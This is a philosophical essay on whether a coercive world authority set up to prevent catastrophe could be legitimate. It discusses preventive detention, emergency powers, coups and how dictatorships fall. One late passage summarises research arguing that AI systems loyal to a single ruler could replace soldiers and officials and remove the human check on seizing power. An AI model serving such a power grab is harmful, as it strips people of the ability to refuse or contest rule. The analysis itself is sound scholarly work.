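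Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of fifteen per cent of humanity, does not match Walzer's. That is about 1.2 billion people, more than the population of North and South America combined. Whole communities would disappear if the deaths fell on a few countries, but if they were spread evenly across the world, every country would lose about one person in seven and most would probably survive as countries. It would be strange if killing innocent people were permissible to prevent the first outcome but not the second, when the same number of people would die in both.

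Walzer says that an individual may not kill innocent bystanders to save her own life. He admits that he cannot fully explain why a community may do so to survive, unless communities have a kind of transcendence that he does not believe they have. The Encyclopedia also criticizes him for conflating the danger that everybody in a community will be killed with the danger that its way of life will end. Many peoples have kept much of what they valued under foreign occupation, so a threat only to a way of life is a much weaker reason for killing the innocent.

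A world authority would avoid some of these difficulties, because it could justify its actions by the need to prevent billions of deaths rather than by the value of any one nation. But it would face another difficulty, because it would exist to protect everyone. Every innocent person it harmed would be one of the people it was supposed to protect, whereas British leaders killed Germans to protect the British, to whom they had special duties.

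The requirement that the danger be imminent also creates a problem. In Bostrom's case of the blogger with a weapon recipe, supreme emergency could permit drastic measures during the few hours before somebody used the recipe, but not the building of the necessary surveillance system years earlier, when nobody had yet found a black ball. Keeping an ambulance or even an army ready for emergencies is not wrong. But this surveillance system must watch everyone in order to be ready, and watching everyone needs an excuse even before an emergency begins.

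### Prohibitions with a threshold

Another way to allow exceptions is threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that such a prohibition gives way when enough is at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) takes its version of this view from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. According to Moore, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture, but if enough people are in danger, the torture becomes permissible and may even be required.

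Threshold deontology resembles the doctrine of supreme emergency, but it treats the victim differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the act is no longer wrong once the threshold is passed. The official may regret it, but he has committed no crime and has nothing to atone for.

Alexander objects that the threshold is arbitrary. According to Hurd (2018) in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, he worries that deontologists add a threshold only to escape cases that would otherwise refute their theory, and that nothing else in the theory explains it.

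*Deontology and the Arbitrary* develops the objection with a series of cases in which terrorists threaten to kill their hostages unless someone murders an innocent person. Most non-absolutist deontologists would say that the murder is wrong if it saves one hostage but permissible if it saves 400. It must then become permissible at some number in between, say 27, and the deontologist has to explain why the twenty-seventh hostage makes the difference. She thinks that murder is wrong in itself and not because of its results, so she seems to have no common scale on which to weigh it against the hostages' deaths.

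The paper contrasts this with speeding. A driver taking a heart-attack patient to hospital along an empty road has a good excuse for breaking the speed limit. We have some idea how good the excuse is because the reason for breaking the limit is of the same kind as the reason for having it, which is to protect people from death and injury.

Some deontologists reply that a wise person would weigh all the factors and judge where the line falls. The paper calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric" unless the wise person has some basis for deciding how much weight to give each side. Others reply that an exact threshold exists but nobody knows where it is. That is also hard to believe, because we already know everything relevant about the hostages, and it is hard to imagine what we could discover that would show the threshold is 27 and not 26.

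Hurd offers a better reply. Even below the threshold, a deontologist has to explain why the duty not to murder defeats the good of saving two people. Saying that the duty is more stringent already compares the two. Whatever makes the duty stronger when two lives are at stake can also explain why it is weaker when a million are. The problem is therefore not unique to thresholds, because anyone who thinks that murder is worse than letting two people die, but less bad than letting a million die, has to make the same comparison. This reply does not tell us where the threshold is, and Hurd accepts that deontologists still need an account of stringency that doesn't assume the answer.

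According to the paper, the most common reply is that there is no exact number at which the act becomes right. This is plausible. There is no exact minute at which evening becomes night, but midnight is certainly night. Similarly, someone who must choose between one murder and a million deaths can know he is well past the threshold without knowing where it is.

An institution needs a more precise line. To detain people it suspects of planning an attack, it needs a rule its officers can apply in thousands of cases, and that rule must contain a number. Morality may rule out some numbers and leave a wide range open. Legislatures face this problem when they choose a voting age, since 18 is no more correct than 17 or 19. People accept the choice partly because somebody had to make it and they had a say in who did. A stabilising authority that drew its own line could not defend it by pointing out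 that people had a say in who drew it.

Uncertainty causes a further difficulty, which matters more for catastrophes than for hostages. Suppose the threshold for some grave wrong is 1,000 lives. If only deaths that are certain count, the authority could never commit that wrong to prevent a risk, however large. If expected deaths count, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive counts as 8,200 deaths, well past the threshold. Anyone could then justify almost anything by imagining a way for humanity to die out. To avoid this, a defender of thresholds would have to add a second threshold, requiring that the danger be reasonably probable as well as large.

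### Jailing a hundred people to stop one

In the vulnerable world hypothesis, such a rule would have to deal with people who have not yet done anything. Bostrom suggests that a frightened government with no system for monitoring everyone might lock up anybody whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. After the loss of a few great cities in the "easy nukes" scenario, he thinks, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He is predicting what the public would accept and does not say that it would be right.

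The two figures are consistent, because a group of 100 people who each have a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter will contain one plotter on average.

Bostrom also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment. In a world of 8.2 billion people, one in a million is 8,200 plotters. If the authority detained a hundred innocent people for each plotter, it would detain 820,000 innocent people.

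That calculation assumes that the authority finds every plotter and keeps to the ratio. Suppose instead that its test correctly identifies 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which is far more accurate than any psychologist's predictions of rare acts of violence. Most of the people it flags would still be innocent, because plotters are so rare.

| Method | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people detained | Innocent people per plotter caught |
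|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection at Bostrom's ratio | 8,200 | 0 | 820,000 | 100 |
| One test | 8,118 | 82 | 8.2 million | About 1,010 |
| Two tests with unrelated errors | 8,037 | 163 | 8,200 | About 1 |

If the authority relied on one test, it would detain roughly as many innocent people as live in New York City. Each person detained would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, a tenth of the threshold for detention under Bostrom's imagined government. To meet that threshold, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

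The rarer plotters are, the more innocent people the test flags for each plotter it catches. If only one person in ten million were a plotter, the world would have 820 of them. The test would still flag 8.2 million innocent people, or about 10,000 for every plotter it caught. A public that had agreed to jail a hundred innocent people per plotter might not notice that the ratio had changed, because it would see only that the test was 99 per cent accurate.

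Lawyers and philosophers usually ask whether a harmful measure is *proportionate*, meaning that its good outweighs its harm, and whether it is *necessary*, meaning that nothing milder would do nearly as well. The detention scheme does surprisingly well on proportionality in the "easy nukes" case. If each plotter would destroy a city of a million people, someone with a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter represents 10,000 expected deaths, and someone whom the single test flags represents about 1,000. Many people who would never jail an innocent person to save one life might do so to save 1,000. The 82 plotters whom the test missed would kill 82 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity, compared with the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

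A pathogen that could kill billions from one release would be different, because a single plotter could cause the catastrophe. If each of the 82 plotters whom the test missed had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The authority would have jailed 8.2 million innocent people and prevented nothing. If each had only a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 56 per cent. The detentions would then have done a great deal of good, since without them at least one of the 8,200 plotters would almost certainly have succeeded. So a worse danger does not automatically justify harsher measures, because it can make them useless unless they are almost perfect.

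The scheme does much worse on necessity. A second test would reduce the number of innocent detainees from 8.2 million to 8,200, but would miss another 81 plotters. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both flag people who read about explosives, a harmless chemistry teacher will fail both. But even a partly independent test could spare millions of people, so detaining everyone who failed the first test would be unnecessary wherever there was time for a second.

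Bostrom mentions milder measures in his notes. The authority might bar people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need. That could work against a pathogen that requires a laboratory, though not against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Or the authority might leave suspects free but make them wear the freedom tags that everyone wears in the High-tech Panopticon. At the 140 dollars a year that Bostrom supposes, tags for 8.2 million people would cost about 1.15 billion dollars, a thousandth of the cost of tagging the whole world. Eight million innocent people would live under constant surveillance, which is a heavy burden, but they would not be imprisoned. If the tags worked nearly as well as prison, the scale of the danger could not justify prison, since the tags would remove almost as much of that danger.

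### What the detainees would be owed

Threshold deontology offers little guidance about the chemistry teacher once the authority has rightly locked her up, but Nozick offers more. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to others, even for a good cause. He says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether those limits give way in a catastrophe, but he does discuss how far people may restrict others who only might cause harm.

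One of his examples is a driver with epilepsy. He might never hurt anybody, but other people may forbid him to drive if the risk is high enough. Because driving is an ordinary part of life, the ban would put him at a disadvantage, and the people it makes safer must compensate him for that disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. Nobody has to compensate a man who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people for fun, because that is not an ordinary activity that everyone else is free to enjoy.

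Nozick applies the same principle to preventive detention. If the public may ever lock up people who are only thought to be dangerous, it must compensate them for what they lose. He imagines a fenced and guarded place with resort hotels and sports facilities, pleasant enough that some people would try to get themselves sent there. He wants to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to propose building such a place, and he expects the cost to seriously limit how many people they detain.

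This might not be much of a limit against the kind of danger Bostrom imagines. Suppose a comfortable place in such a resort costs 50,000 dollars a year. Housing 820,000 people would cost 41 billion dollars a year, and housing 8.2 million would cost 410 billion. The larger sum is still only a little over a third of the cost of tagging everyone in the world, and a public that had seen cities destroyed would gladly pay it.

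Money also can't replace everything that a detainee loses. The teacher might accept a good hotel as fair compensation for a month's detention, but nothing would compensate her for missing her daughter's childhood. Nozick recognises that detention harms some people more than others, and that it may be wrong to make someone live among others who really are dangerous, even in comfortable conditions.

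Nozick raises a deeper objection in his discussion of pre-emptive attack. He argues that an act is not yet wrong if it would be harmless unless the person later decided to do wrong, and that others may not forbid it unless it is already part of a plan to do that later wrong. On this view, a government may stop a plotter who has bought the materials and chosen the city, but it may not detain someone who has merely answered a questionnaire in a worrying way, because that would treat her as if she had no further choice to make. The government might reply that its indicators predict choices as well as anything else, and that her future victims should not have to rely on her changing her mind. But if people with her answers have a 1 per cent chance of attacking, the government would be wrong about 99 in every 100 it detained.

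### An emergency without an end

The case for detaining the teacher also supports releasing her when the danger is over. Most thinking about emergency powers assumes that the danger will end. The Roman republic could appoint a dictator to deal with a crisis, but his term normally lasted no more than six months, after which the ordinary magistrates took over again.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921): a commissarial dictator, who suspends a constitution to save it and restores it when the danger is past, and a sovereign dictator, who uses the crisis to create a new one. In *Political Theology* (1922), he argued that the sovereign is whoever decides that there is an exception to the ordinary law, because no law can describe every emergency in advance. He was right about that limit of law, but it does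 not follow that whoever declares an emergency should be free of all rules during it or should decide when it is over.

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), Nomi Claire Lazar rejects the sharp division between normal and exceptional times, arguing that the same values apply in both, though their weight may differ. Governments already limit liberty for safety in normal times, for example when they quarantine a traveller with a dangerous infection. During an emergency, people still have rights, and officials still have to answer for what they do. On her view, therefore, an official who wants to set a right aside has to show that the particular danger requires it, and cannot just announce that the times are abnormal.

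Bostrom's argument is a bigger problem for Schmitt's account than for Lazar's. Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when someone develops an affordable defence, or when people lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, and the danger that justified a commissarial dictator's powers never passes. He would then never restore the constitution, and so would become a sovereign dictator without deciding to.

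Permanence also increases the number of innocent people detained. About 130 million people are born each year. If one in a million of them grew up to be a plotter, there would be about 130 new plotters every year, and the single test would flag about 130,000 more innocent people. These people would have no sentence to finish, because they would have committed no crime. They would be detained for as long as they tested as dangerous, possibly for life.

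*Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), by the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, compares six cases in which the United Nations Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO) or the European Union took emergency powers. In some cases the powers became a normal part of the organisation's authority, while in others opponents reversed or contained them.

Emergency measures can become normal powers, as they did after the WHO's response to the lung disease SARS in 2003. China had concealed the outbreak, and the international health regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO nevertheless criticised China publicly and warned travellers to avoid several affected places, which cost those places a great deal of money. The outbreak ended within months, and many people thought the WHO had acted well. In 2005, its member states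 wrote much of what it had done into new regulations, which allow its director-general to declare an international health emergency.

In 2009, by contrast, the WHO declared swine flu a pandemic on the advice of a committee whose members it did not name, and governments bought large stocks of vaccine. The disease turned out to be milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and being too close to the drug companies. The WHO later began to name the members of such committees, and loosened the link between its pandemic alerts and what governments were expected to do.

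The Security Council's blacklist of suspected terrorists is closer to Bostrom's detention scheme. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council greatly expanded the list. Every state had to freeze the assets of the people on it and stop them from travelling. They had no hearing and often could not learn the evidence against them. In 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled the European measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had had no chance to defend himself. The Council kept the list, but in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, and in 2011 it made her recommendations much harder to overrule.

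Kreuder-Sonnen explains the difference by who won the public argument over proportionality. An organisation kept its powers if it could persuade others that they had been proportionate to the danger, but had to make concessions if critics could show that they were excessive. He finds that this explains the outcomes better than the organisations' formal design or the relative power of the states involved.

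Six cases are not many, and none of these organisations had its own police. The WHO could only advise. The Security Council relied on states to freeze the accounts, so European judges could refuse to uphold the blacklist until the Council changed its procedures. A stabilising authority with the power to coerce any state could force such judges to comply.

The inspectorate would also have an advantage in public argument. Critics of the WHO could compare its swine flu warnings with what happened, but years without a plague would prove little about whether the inspectorate's detentions had been needed. If Kreuder-Sonnen is right about why powers shrink, the inspectorate's powers would be unusually likely to stay.

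Bostrom acknowledges part of this problem. He quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that even if officials used a system of cameras in people's homes lawfully for many years, the system would be hard to dismantle if worse people took control of it. An expiry date would help only if someone other than the authority could decide whether to renew its powers.

Emergency arguments can still have some force when the danger lasts for a very long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a politician who inherits an unjust war and cannot stop it at once without causing even worse harm. She may have to continue it for a while, but she must use that time to end it and to change the policies that led to it. If she doesn't try, her appeal to necessity "should ring hollow". Similarly, a stabilising authority could plead necessity for detaining innocent people only while it was seriously trying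 to make detention unnecessary, by developing vaccines, better tests or some other defence against the weapon. If it spent its whole budget on guards and none on such defences, it would be choosing to prolong the emergency.

If no defence were possible, the detentions would become the authority's normal way of governing rather than an exception. It would then have to justify them as it would any other permanent law, to people who would live under them all their lives.

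## Can a world authority founded by force become legitimate later?

A permanent authority would at least have time to improve. Many of today's governments descend from conquerors or usurpers, and hardly anyone thinks the British Parliament lacks the right to rule because of the Norman invasion of 1066. Perhaps a superpower or a small group could seize control of the world to prevent a catastrophe, and its successors could later govern legitimately.

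Most of the theories discussed earlier allow an authority founded by force to become legitimate later. For Raz, an authority's origins do not matter if people now do better by following its directives. For a democratic theorist, an authority can gain a right to rule once its subjects have an equal say. Even Simmons, who cares most about a state's history, could accept that a regime is legitimate over people who consent to it, even if it conquered their grandparents. This legitimacy would not be retroactive, so the soldiers who stormed the laboratories in the first year may have done wrong even if the world parliament is legitimate a century later. It is much less clear that rulers who had seized the whole world would ever give anyone an equal say or a real chance to refuse consent.

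### Power first, legitimacy afterwards

In *The Problem of Global Justice*, Thomas Nagel (2005) argues that legitimate world institutions will probably grow out of illegitimate ones. His subject is social and economic justice, such as equal opportunity and a fair distribution of wealth. He sets aside war crimes and the relief of starvation, which he thinks raise separate duties.

Nagel starts from Hobbes's claim that there is no real justice without a sovereign. Justice depends on what large numbers of people do together over a long time. Someone who pays a fair tax when nobody else does loses money without creating even part of a fair tax system. People therefore need assurance that others will comply, and Nagel thinks that in a large population only a central authority with a monopoly of force can provide it. Hobbes assumed that people act from self-interest, but Nagel argues that sincere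 believers in justice would need the same assurance, because somebody would still have to set the rules and a few defectors could make the system collapse.

He then compares two views of what this means for the world. On the cosmopolitan view, everyone owes fairness to everyone else, and the division of the world into states unfortunately gets in the way. On the political view, which he takes from John Rawls and thinks is probably correct, living under a common state creates the duty. Citizens must obey laws that officials make in their name, and they share responsibility for the inequalities those laws allow, so they may ask why they should accept those inequalities. An immigration law may affect a foreigner just as deeply, but officials do not make it in her name or ask her to accept it, so they must respect her basic human rights but do not owe her equality.

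Both views imply that full justice for the world would require a world sovereign, but they disagree about whether its absence is a moral failing. On the political view, nobody has a duty to create one, but people who lived under one would owe each other justice, just as people have no duty to marry but take on duties to each other if they do.

Existing global bodies such as the World Trade Organization are far from sovereign, because they leave enforcement to separate states. Nagel thinks the world needs stronger bodies to deal with problems such as global warming. But a body that could impose its decisions would face demands for democracy and for a fair sharing of burdens, and he thinks this is partly why rich countries resist such bodies.

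Nagel expects legitimate global institutions to develop from illegitimate ones. Within countries, rulers usually concentrated power first, and their subjects then demanded a say in how they used it. The founders of the United States protected slavery because the thirteen former colonies would not otherwise have agreed unanimously to unite. Lincoln later fought to preserve the Union because, Nagel says, he knew that progress towards democracy and justice depended on keeping sovereign power over the whole territory. Nagel calls unjust and illegitimate regimes "necessary precursors" of legitimate ones because they create a central power that people can contest and perhaps redirect without destroying it. He expects that powerful states will set up openly unfair global institutions that suit their interests, and that other people will then press for reform.

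Nagel presents this as speculation about what is likely and does not urge anyone to set up an unjust world power. He also says that conquest, which created many of today's states, is no longer an option on a larger scale. His prediction therefore fits an unequal bargain among great powers better than Bostrom's scenario of a superpower imposing a scheme by itself.

Several critics reject Nagel's first step. In *Indifference to the World* (Mises Review, 2005), David Gordon replies from a libertarian position that a minimal state or even private protection agencies could keep the peace. *The World State and Distributive Justice* argues that a world state is neither necessary nor sufficient for justice among nations, since states could carry out the principles of justice through international agreements. But even if fairness doesn't require a sovereign, Nagel could still be right that institutions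 become powerful before they become fair.

Even if nearly every legitimate government grew out of an illegitimate one, most illegitimate governments may never become legitimate. The Roman emperors, for example, ruled western Europe for about five centuries without giving their subjects a vote on who governed them. Nagel's examples show that reform can follow the concentration of power, but not how often it does.

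Nagel's theory also has a problem with dictatorships. *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, records that two people in the class wondered whether the theory weakens the case for equality under a dictator, because his subjects have less responsibility for the laws. That would be a perverse result, and it would make a world despotism the easiest regime to excuse. Nagel can reply that justice applies to any organisation that claims legitimacy and the right to enforce its decisions. A stabilising authority makes that claim, but a superpower that merely threatens to bomb laboratories does not. The superpower would therefore violate people's basic rights without owing them the fuller justice that citizens can demand.

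### A coup at the Security Council

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö recommends, as a last resort, something close to what Nagel predicts. He had argued for years that only a world government could deal with war and global warming, and that it should answer to an elected world parliament. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), he accepts that such a government cannot be established democratically.

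The collective action problem that makes a world government necessary also makes one hard to create. All countries would be better off if all of them cut emissions, but each would do best if the others cut theirs and it did not. Politicians who want to stay in office have to serve their own voters, so they try to secure an exemption for their country. A world government could stop this by making the cuts compulsory. But to create one, each country would have to give up its sovereignty and its army, and none wants to do so until it sees the others doing the same.

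Tännsjö once proposed adding a parliamentary assembly to the United Nations while countries with safe borders gradually handed over military forces to the Security Council in return for guarantees of protection. He now calls this plan "overly naïve", since it might take centuries. He also fears that a slow climate disaster would make cooperation harder, because rich countries would close their borders to refugees and each government would look after its own people. A sudden shock, such as the collapse of glaciers in West Antarctica, might instead make the common danger obvious.

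In that case, he hopes that an existing body would carry out a global coup. He rejects the World Bank because it has no army and its voting rules favour the West, and proposes the UN Security Council instead. The idea came to him in 2018, when the Council's members met at a Swedish country house and he noticed that they were ordinary people. The members would conspire, ideally with the tacit support of their governments, and any who were ordered to veto the takeover would ignore the order. The new government would deal only with global warming. It would share out refugees and costs, forbid countries to secede, and enforce its decisions through sanctions and the armies of powerful member states.

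A mass movement would have to support the coup, but most people would not need to take part. Tännsjö cites a survey of the Arab Spring in which 8 per cent of respondents in Egypt and 16 per cent in Tunisia said they had joined the protests.

Tännsjö expects democracy to follow because the despots would need people's cooperation. People would have to make large sacrifices, and would do so willingly only if they knew that others were doing their part and that the burdens were fair. He thinks only a global democracy could assure them of both. He also cites the political theorist Robert Goodin's observation that rulers who become accountable to more people in a crisis almost never become accountable to fewer again.

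Tännsjö developed the proposal in *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023). Opponents of world government often point out that nobody has ever founded a state without violence. Tännsjö accepts that founding a world state would involve violence too, and warns that the attempt may fail. His position is unusual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern supporters of the idea have generally wanted gradual reform of global institutions, not the wholesale removal of sovereign states.

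The plan does not easily overcome the obstacle that Tännsjö identifies. An ambassador on the Security Council commands no troops, and a government that disliked the coup could replace him the next day. If the most powerful governments all supported the coup, they could probably have signed a treaty instead. A coup might be quicker than a treaty and harder to undo, but it would still need those governments' agreement.

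His path back to democracy also depends on the governments that carried out the coup. He points out that the UN General Assembly can call a conference to revise the Charter, and that no country can veto that call. But he adds that all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify the result, so any one of them could keep the despotism in place.

The pressure for democracy would also depend on the danger. Rulers who needed the help of only a few hundred laboratories to control a pathogen would have little reason to bargain with the rest of humanity. Tännsjö mentions terrorists spreading deadly viruses as another existential threat, but says global heating is special because it comes with a timeline. An engineered virus might give no visible sign that a coup was needed until the catastrophe had begun.

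### Kant on founders and subjects

Kant warned against this kind of government in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush the seeds of goodness and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of free states.

Tännsjö replies that this may be true of some laws, which a world government should therefore leave alone, but is false of problems that nobody can solve on a smaller scale. His reply answers the worry about distance, which modern surveillance weakens further, since an officer can now watch a village on another continent. The worry about despotism remains, because a world government with enough force to control emissions everywhere could also use that force for other things, and no outsider could hold it to its original task.

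Kant thought that, in practice, we can count on a lawful order to begin only through force. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he told subjects not to search for faults in their government's origins as an excuse for disobeying it. He held that once a revolution has succeeded, people have a duty to obey the new government, even if the revolution was wrong.

Kant would not allow Tännsjö's plotters to seize power, even though everyone would have to obey them once they had. He considers the objection that the whole earth might still be lawless if people had always had scruples about using force to establish law, and replies that good intentions cannot wash away the stain of unjust means. He also thinks that individuals without a government may force one another to accept one, but that states may not do the same to other states, because each already has its own legal order.

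So the founders could be wrong to set up a world state even if their subjects would be wrong to rebel against it. Patrick Taylor Smith is more willing to let the founders act. He suggests that people who try to create global institutions free of domination may have to do wrong and hope that success will justify them. But if the reforms never came, their subjects would suffer most of the harm.

Even if subjects have a duty to obey their ruler, the ruler may have governed wrongly. Kant says that rulers have a duty to reform their states into republics, but he denies that subjects may use force to make them do so. In a world of many states, he could at least expect competition to push rulers toward reform, but a world state would have no competitors.

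### The first nuclear years

During the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, the world came close to the situation these writers discuss. Other countries would soon be able to build the bomb, and many people thought only a world authority could prevent nuclear war.

In *Icarus* (1924), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that a world government would probably come about only by force, and would at first be cruel and despotic. He thought its rulers would become less tyrannical once they felt secure, and that a fuller democracy might then be possible.

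After Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell argued that the United States and its allies should form an international government with sole control of nuclear weapons and press the Soviet Union to join before it had bombs of its own. He was prepared to threaten war, although he expected the Soviet leaders to give way. In a 1959 BBC interview, he acknowledged having held this view and said that nobody could make such a threat without being prepared to have his bluff called.

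No government adopted the idea, and the threat would have been weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while the Soviet army remained strong enough to overrun much of western Europe.

The American government tried to establish international control of atomic energy by agreement. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant run by a nation would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was secretly making bombs.

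In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, then set up controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it went no further.

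Each side had reason to distrust the other's timetable. Under the American one, Soviet leaders would have admitted foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, and faced punishment decided by a body in which America's friends had a large majority. Under the Soviet one, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb program, which Stalin already had. This is Tännsjö's transition problem, in which nobody will move until the others have.

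These events suggest that even a frightening new weapon and a temporary monopoly on it may not produce a world authority, by force or by agreement. Because nobody founded one, the events don't show what such an authority would later have become.

A weaker, later arrangement is a better test of Nagel's prediction. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and required its other members to do without the bomb and accept inspections. The powerful states found this unequal bargain acceptable, and others have pressed them to make it fairer ever since, as Nagel would expect. But after half a century, the five powers had still not given up their weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined it. The five powers also could not stop other countries from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas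 a stabilising authority would allow no exit.

### A despotism with nothing outside it

National dictatorships have often fallen with help from abroad. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime. About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands more escaped, and growing crowds of those who stayed demanded change. Many East Germans had watched West German television for years, so they knew that people who spoke their language lived differently. The Soviet Union, worn down by its rivalry with the West, did not send tanks to save the East German regime.

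People under a world despotism would have no open border to reach and no foreign television to watch, and the regime would have no rival to keep up with. Bostrom describes world government as a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology captured it, he writes, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

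The American law professor Ilya Somin bases much of his case against world government on people's inability to leave it. People who can move away put pressure on their rulers to treat them decently. They also have a good reason to learn about other places, because moving changes a family's life, whereas a single vote almost never changes an election result. Under a world government, people could at most move between provinces under the same central government. This objection also applies to a democratic world government, but it is much more serious for a despotic one, where people could not vote their rulers out either.

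Rebels would also lack allies. In the student blog post *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, Ella (2023) points out that the American colonists defeated Britain with help from France, Spain and the Netherlands. If all the rich countries benefited from an unjust world regime, none would have a reason to help its victims. A reader of the post suggested the French Revolution as a better model, since the revolutionaries took over their state rather than leaving it. Rebels against a world despotism would have to do the same, but its army could fight them without worrying about a foreign enemy.

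Kant and Russell disagreed about whether rulers treat their subjects better when they have no rivals. Kant thought that rulers grant freedom partly because they need a rich and energetic population to compete with other states. He claimed in 1786 that China had no freedom left because it had no powerful neighbour to fear. He knew little about China, but the mechanism is plausible. Russell thought that rivalry makes rulers harsh and that secure ones relax. There is historical evidence for both views. Britain gave the vote to millions of working-class men and to many women at the end of the First World War, but governments at war also censor newspapers and imprison dissenters. A ruler without enemies might have less reason to be cruel, but he would also need his subjects less, and Tännsjö's route to democracy depends on that need.

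### How dictators lose power

A world despotism might fall even with no foreign states to overthrow it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as soldiers and members of the government removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings or public pressure for democracy removed 62, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed only 16.

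A world dictator would still have generals, ministers and bodyguards, and some of them would want to replace him. Suppose that a national dictator has a 5 per cent chance of falling in any year, and that only insiders could topple a world dictator. If Svolik's proportions held, the world dictator's yearly chance of falling would be about 3.4 per cent. The figures below are illustrative and assume that this chance stays the same every year.

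| Who could remove the dictator | Yearly chance of falling | Even chance of falling within | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, the public and foreigners | 5% | 14 years | 0.6% |
| Insiders only | 3.4% | 20 years | 3% |
| Insiders, at a tenth of the usual rate | 0.34% | About 200 years | 71% |
| Insiders, at a hundredth of the usual rate | 0.034% | About 2,000 years | 97% |

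On these figures, protecting the ruler from his own staff makes far more difference than removing every outside threat, which has little effect. Counting interventions understates foreign influence, however, because officers often turn against a dictator after he has lost a war or run out of foreign money. Dictatorship can also outlast the dictator, and insiders could replace one world despot with another indefinitely. The rebel leader who overthrew China's Mongol rulers in 1368 made himself emperor and founded the Ming dynasty, which ruled for nearly three centuries.

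Recent writers on artificial intelligence think that the threat from insiders could disappear too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work and were loyal to one person or a small group, this check would be gone. William MacAskill (2025) adds in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a regime could have AI systems enforce its constitution, and keep checking them against stored copies so that their aims did not drift over the generations. A ruler who could extend his life indefinitely would also remove the death of dictators as one of the most reliable causes of political change.

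These arguments concern systems that nobody has yet built, and they assume that the AI would stay loyal and that its makers could verify this. If the AI did stay loyal, a world despotism would belong near the bottom of the table. Nagel's prediction would then fail at its crucial step, because people could see that the central power was illegitimate but have no way to contest it.

A supporter of the coup could reply that a catastrophe may be irreversible too. This reply is strong if the alternative is extinction, but weaker if it is devastation in Bostrom's sense, because the survivors could recover and could still choose how to govern themselves.

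### What the founders leave behind

The founders' decisions would affect their successors' chances of reforming the regime. If the founders left several countries with their own armies and governments, those countries could refuse to enforce an outrageous order. Tännsjö's Security Council would start with this check on its power because it would have to borrow its members' troops, but a single superpower that disarmed everybody else would not. Dispersing force in this way makes reform possible, but it also makes the authority less reliable at stopping a catastrophe, because members that are able to resist tyranny could also resist inspections.

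It would help if the founders claimed to act for everyone, because critics could later hold the authority to that claim, even if the founders didn't mean it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech while Stalin was having people shot, but in 1965 demonstrators in Moscow could demand that the government respect its own constitution. American opponents of slavery likewise quoted the Declaration of Independence. Critics of rulers who openly govern by force alone have no such promises to quote, although they can still appeal to the victims' rights.

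The violence of the founding would matter most for its effect on the founders' willingness to step down. The worse their crimes, the more dangerous it would seem to them to give up power. A ruler who has threatened families and imprisoned thousands of innocent people has good reason to fear prosecution under the next government. In Chile, General Pinochet's regime granted an amnesty in 1978 that covered most of its early crimes, and after he lost a referendum in 1988 he remained head of the army for almost a decade. He gave up the presidency partly because he could keep so much protection. A world despot could receive similar promises, but he would have no foreign country to flee to if his successors broke them.

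## Do illegitimate means weaken the power to prevent catastrophe?

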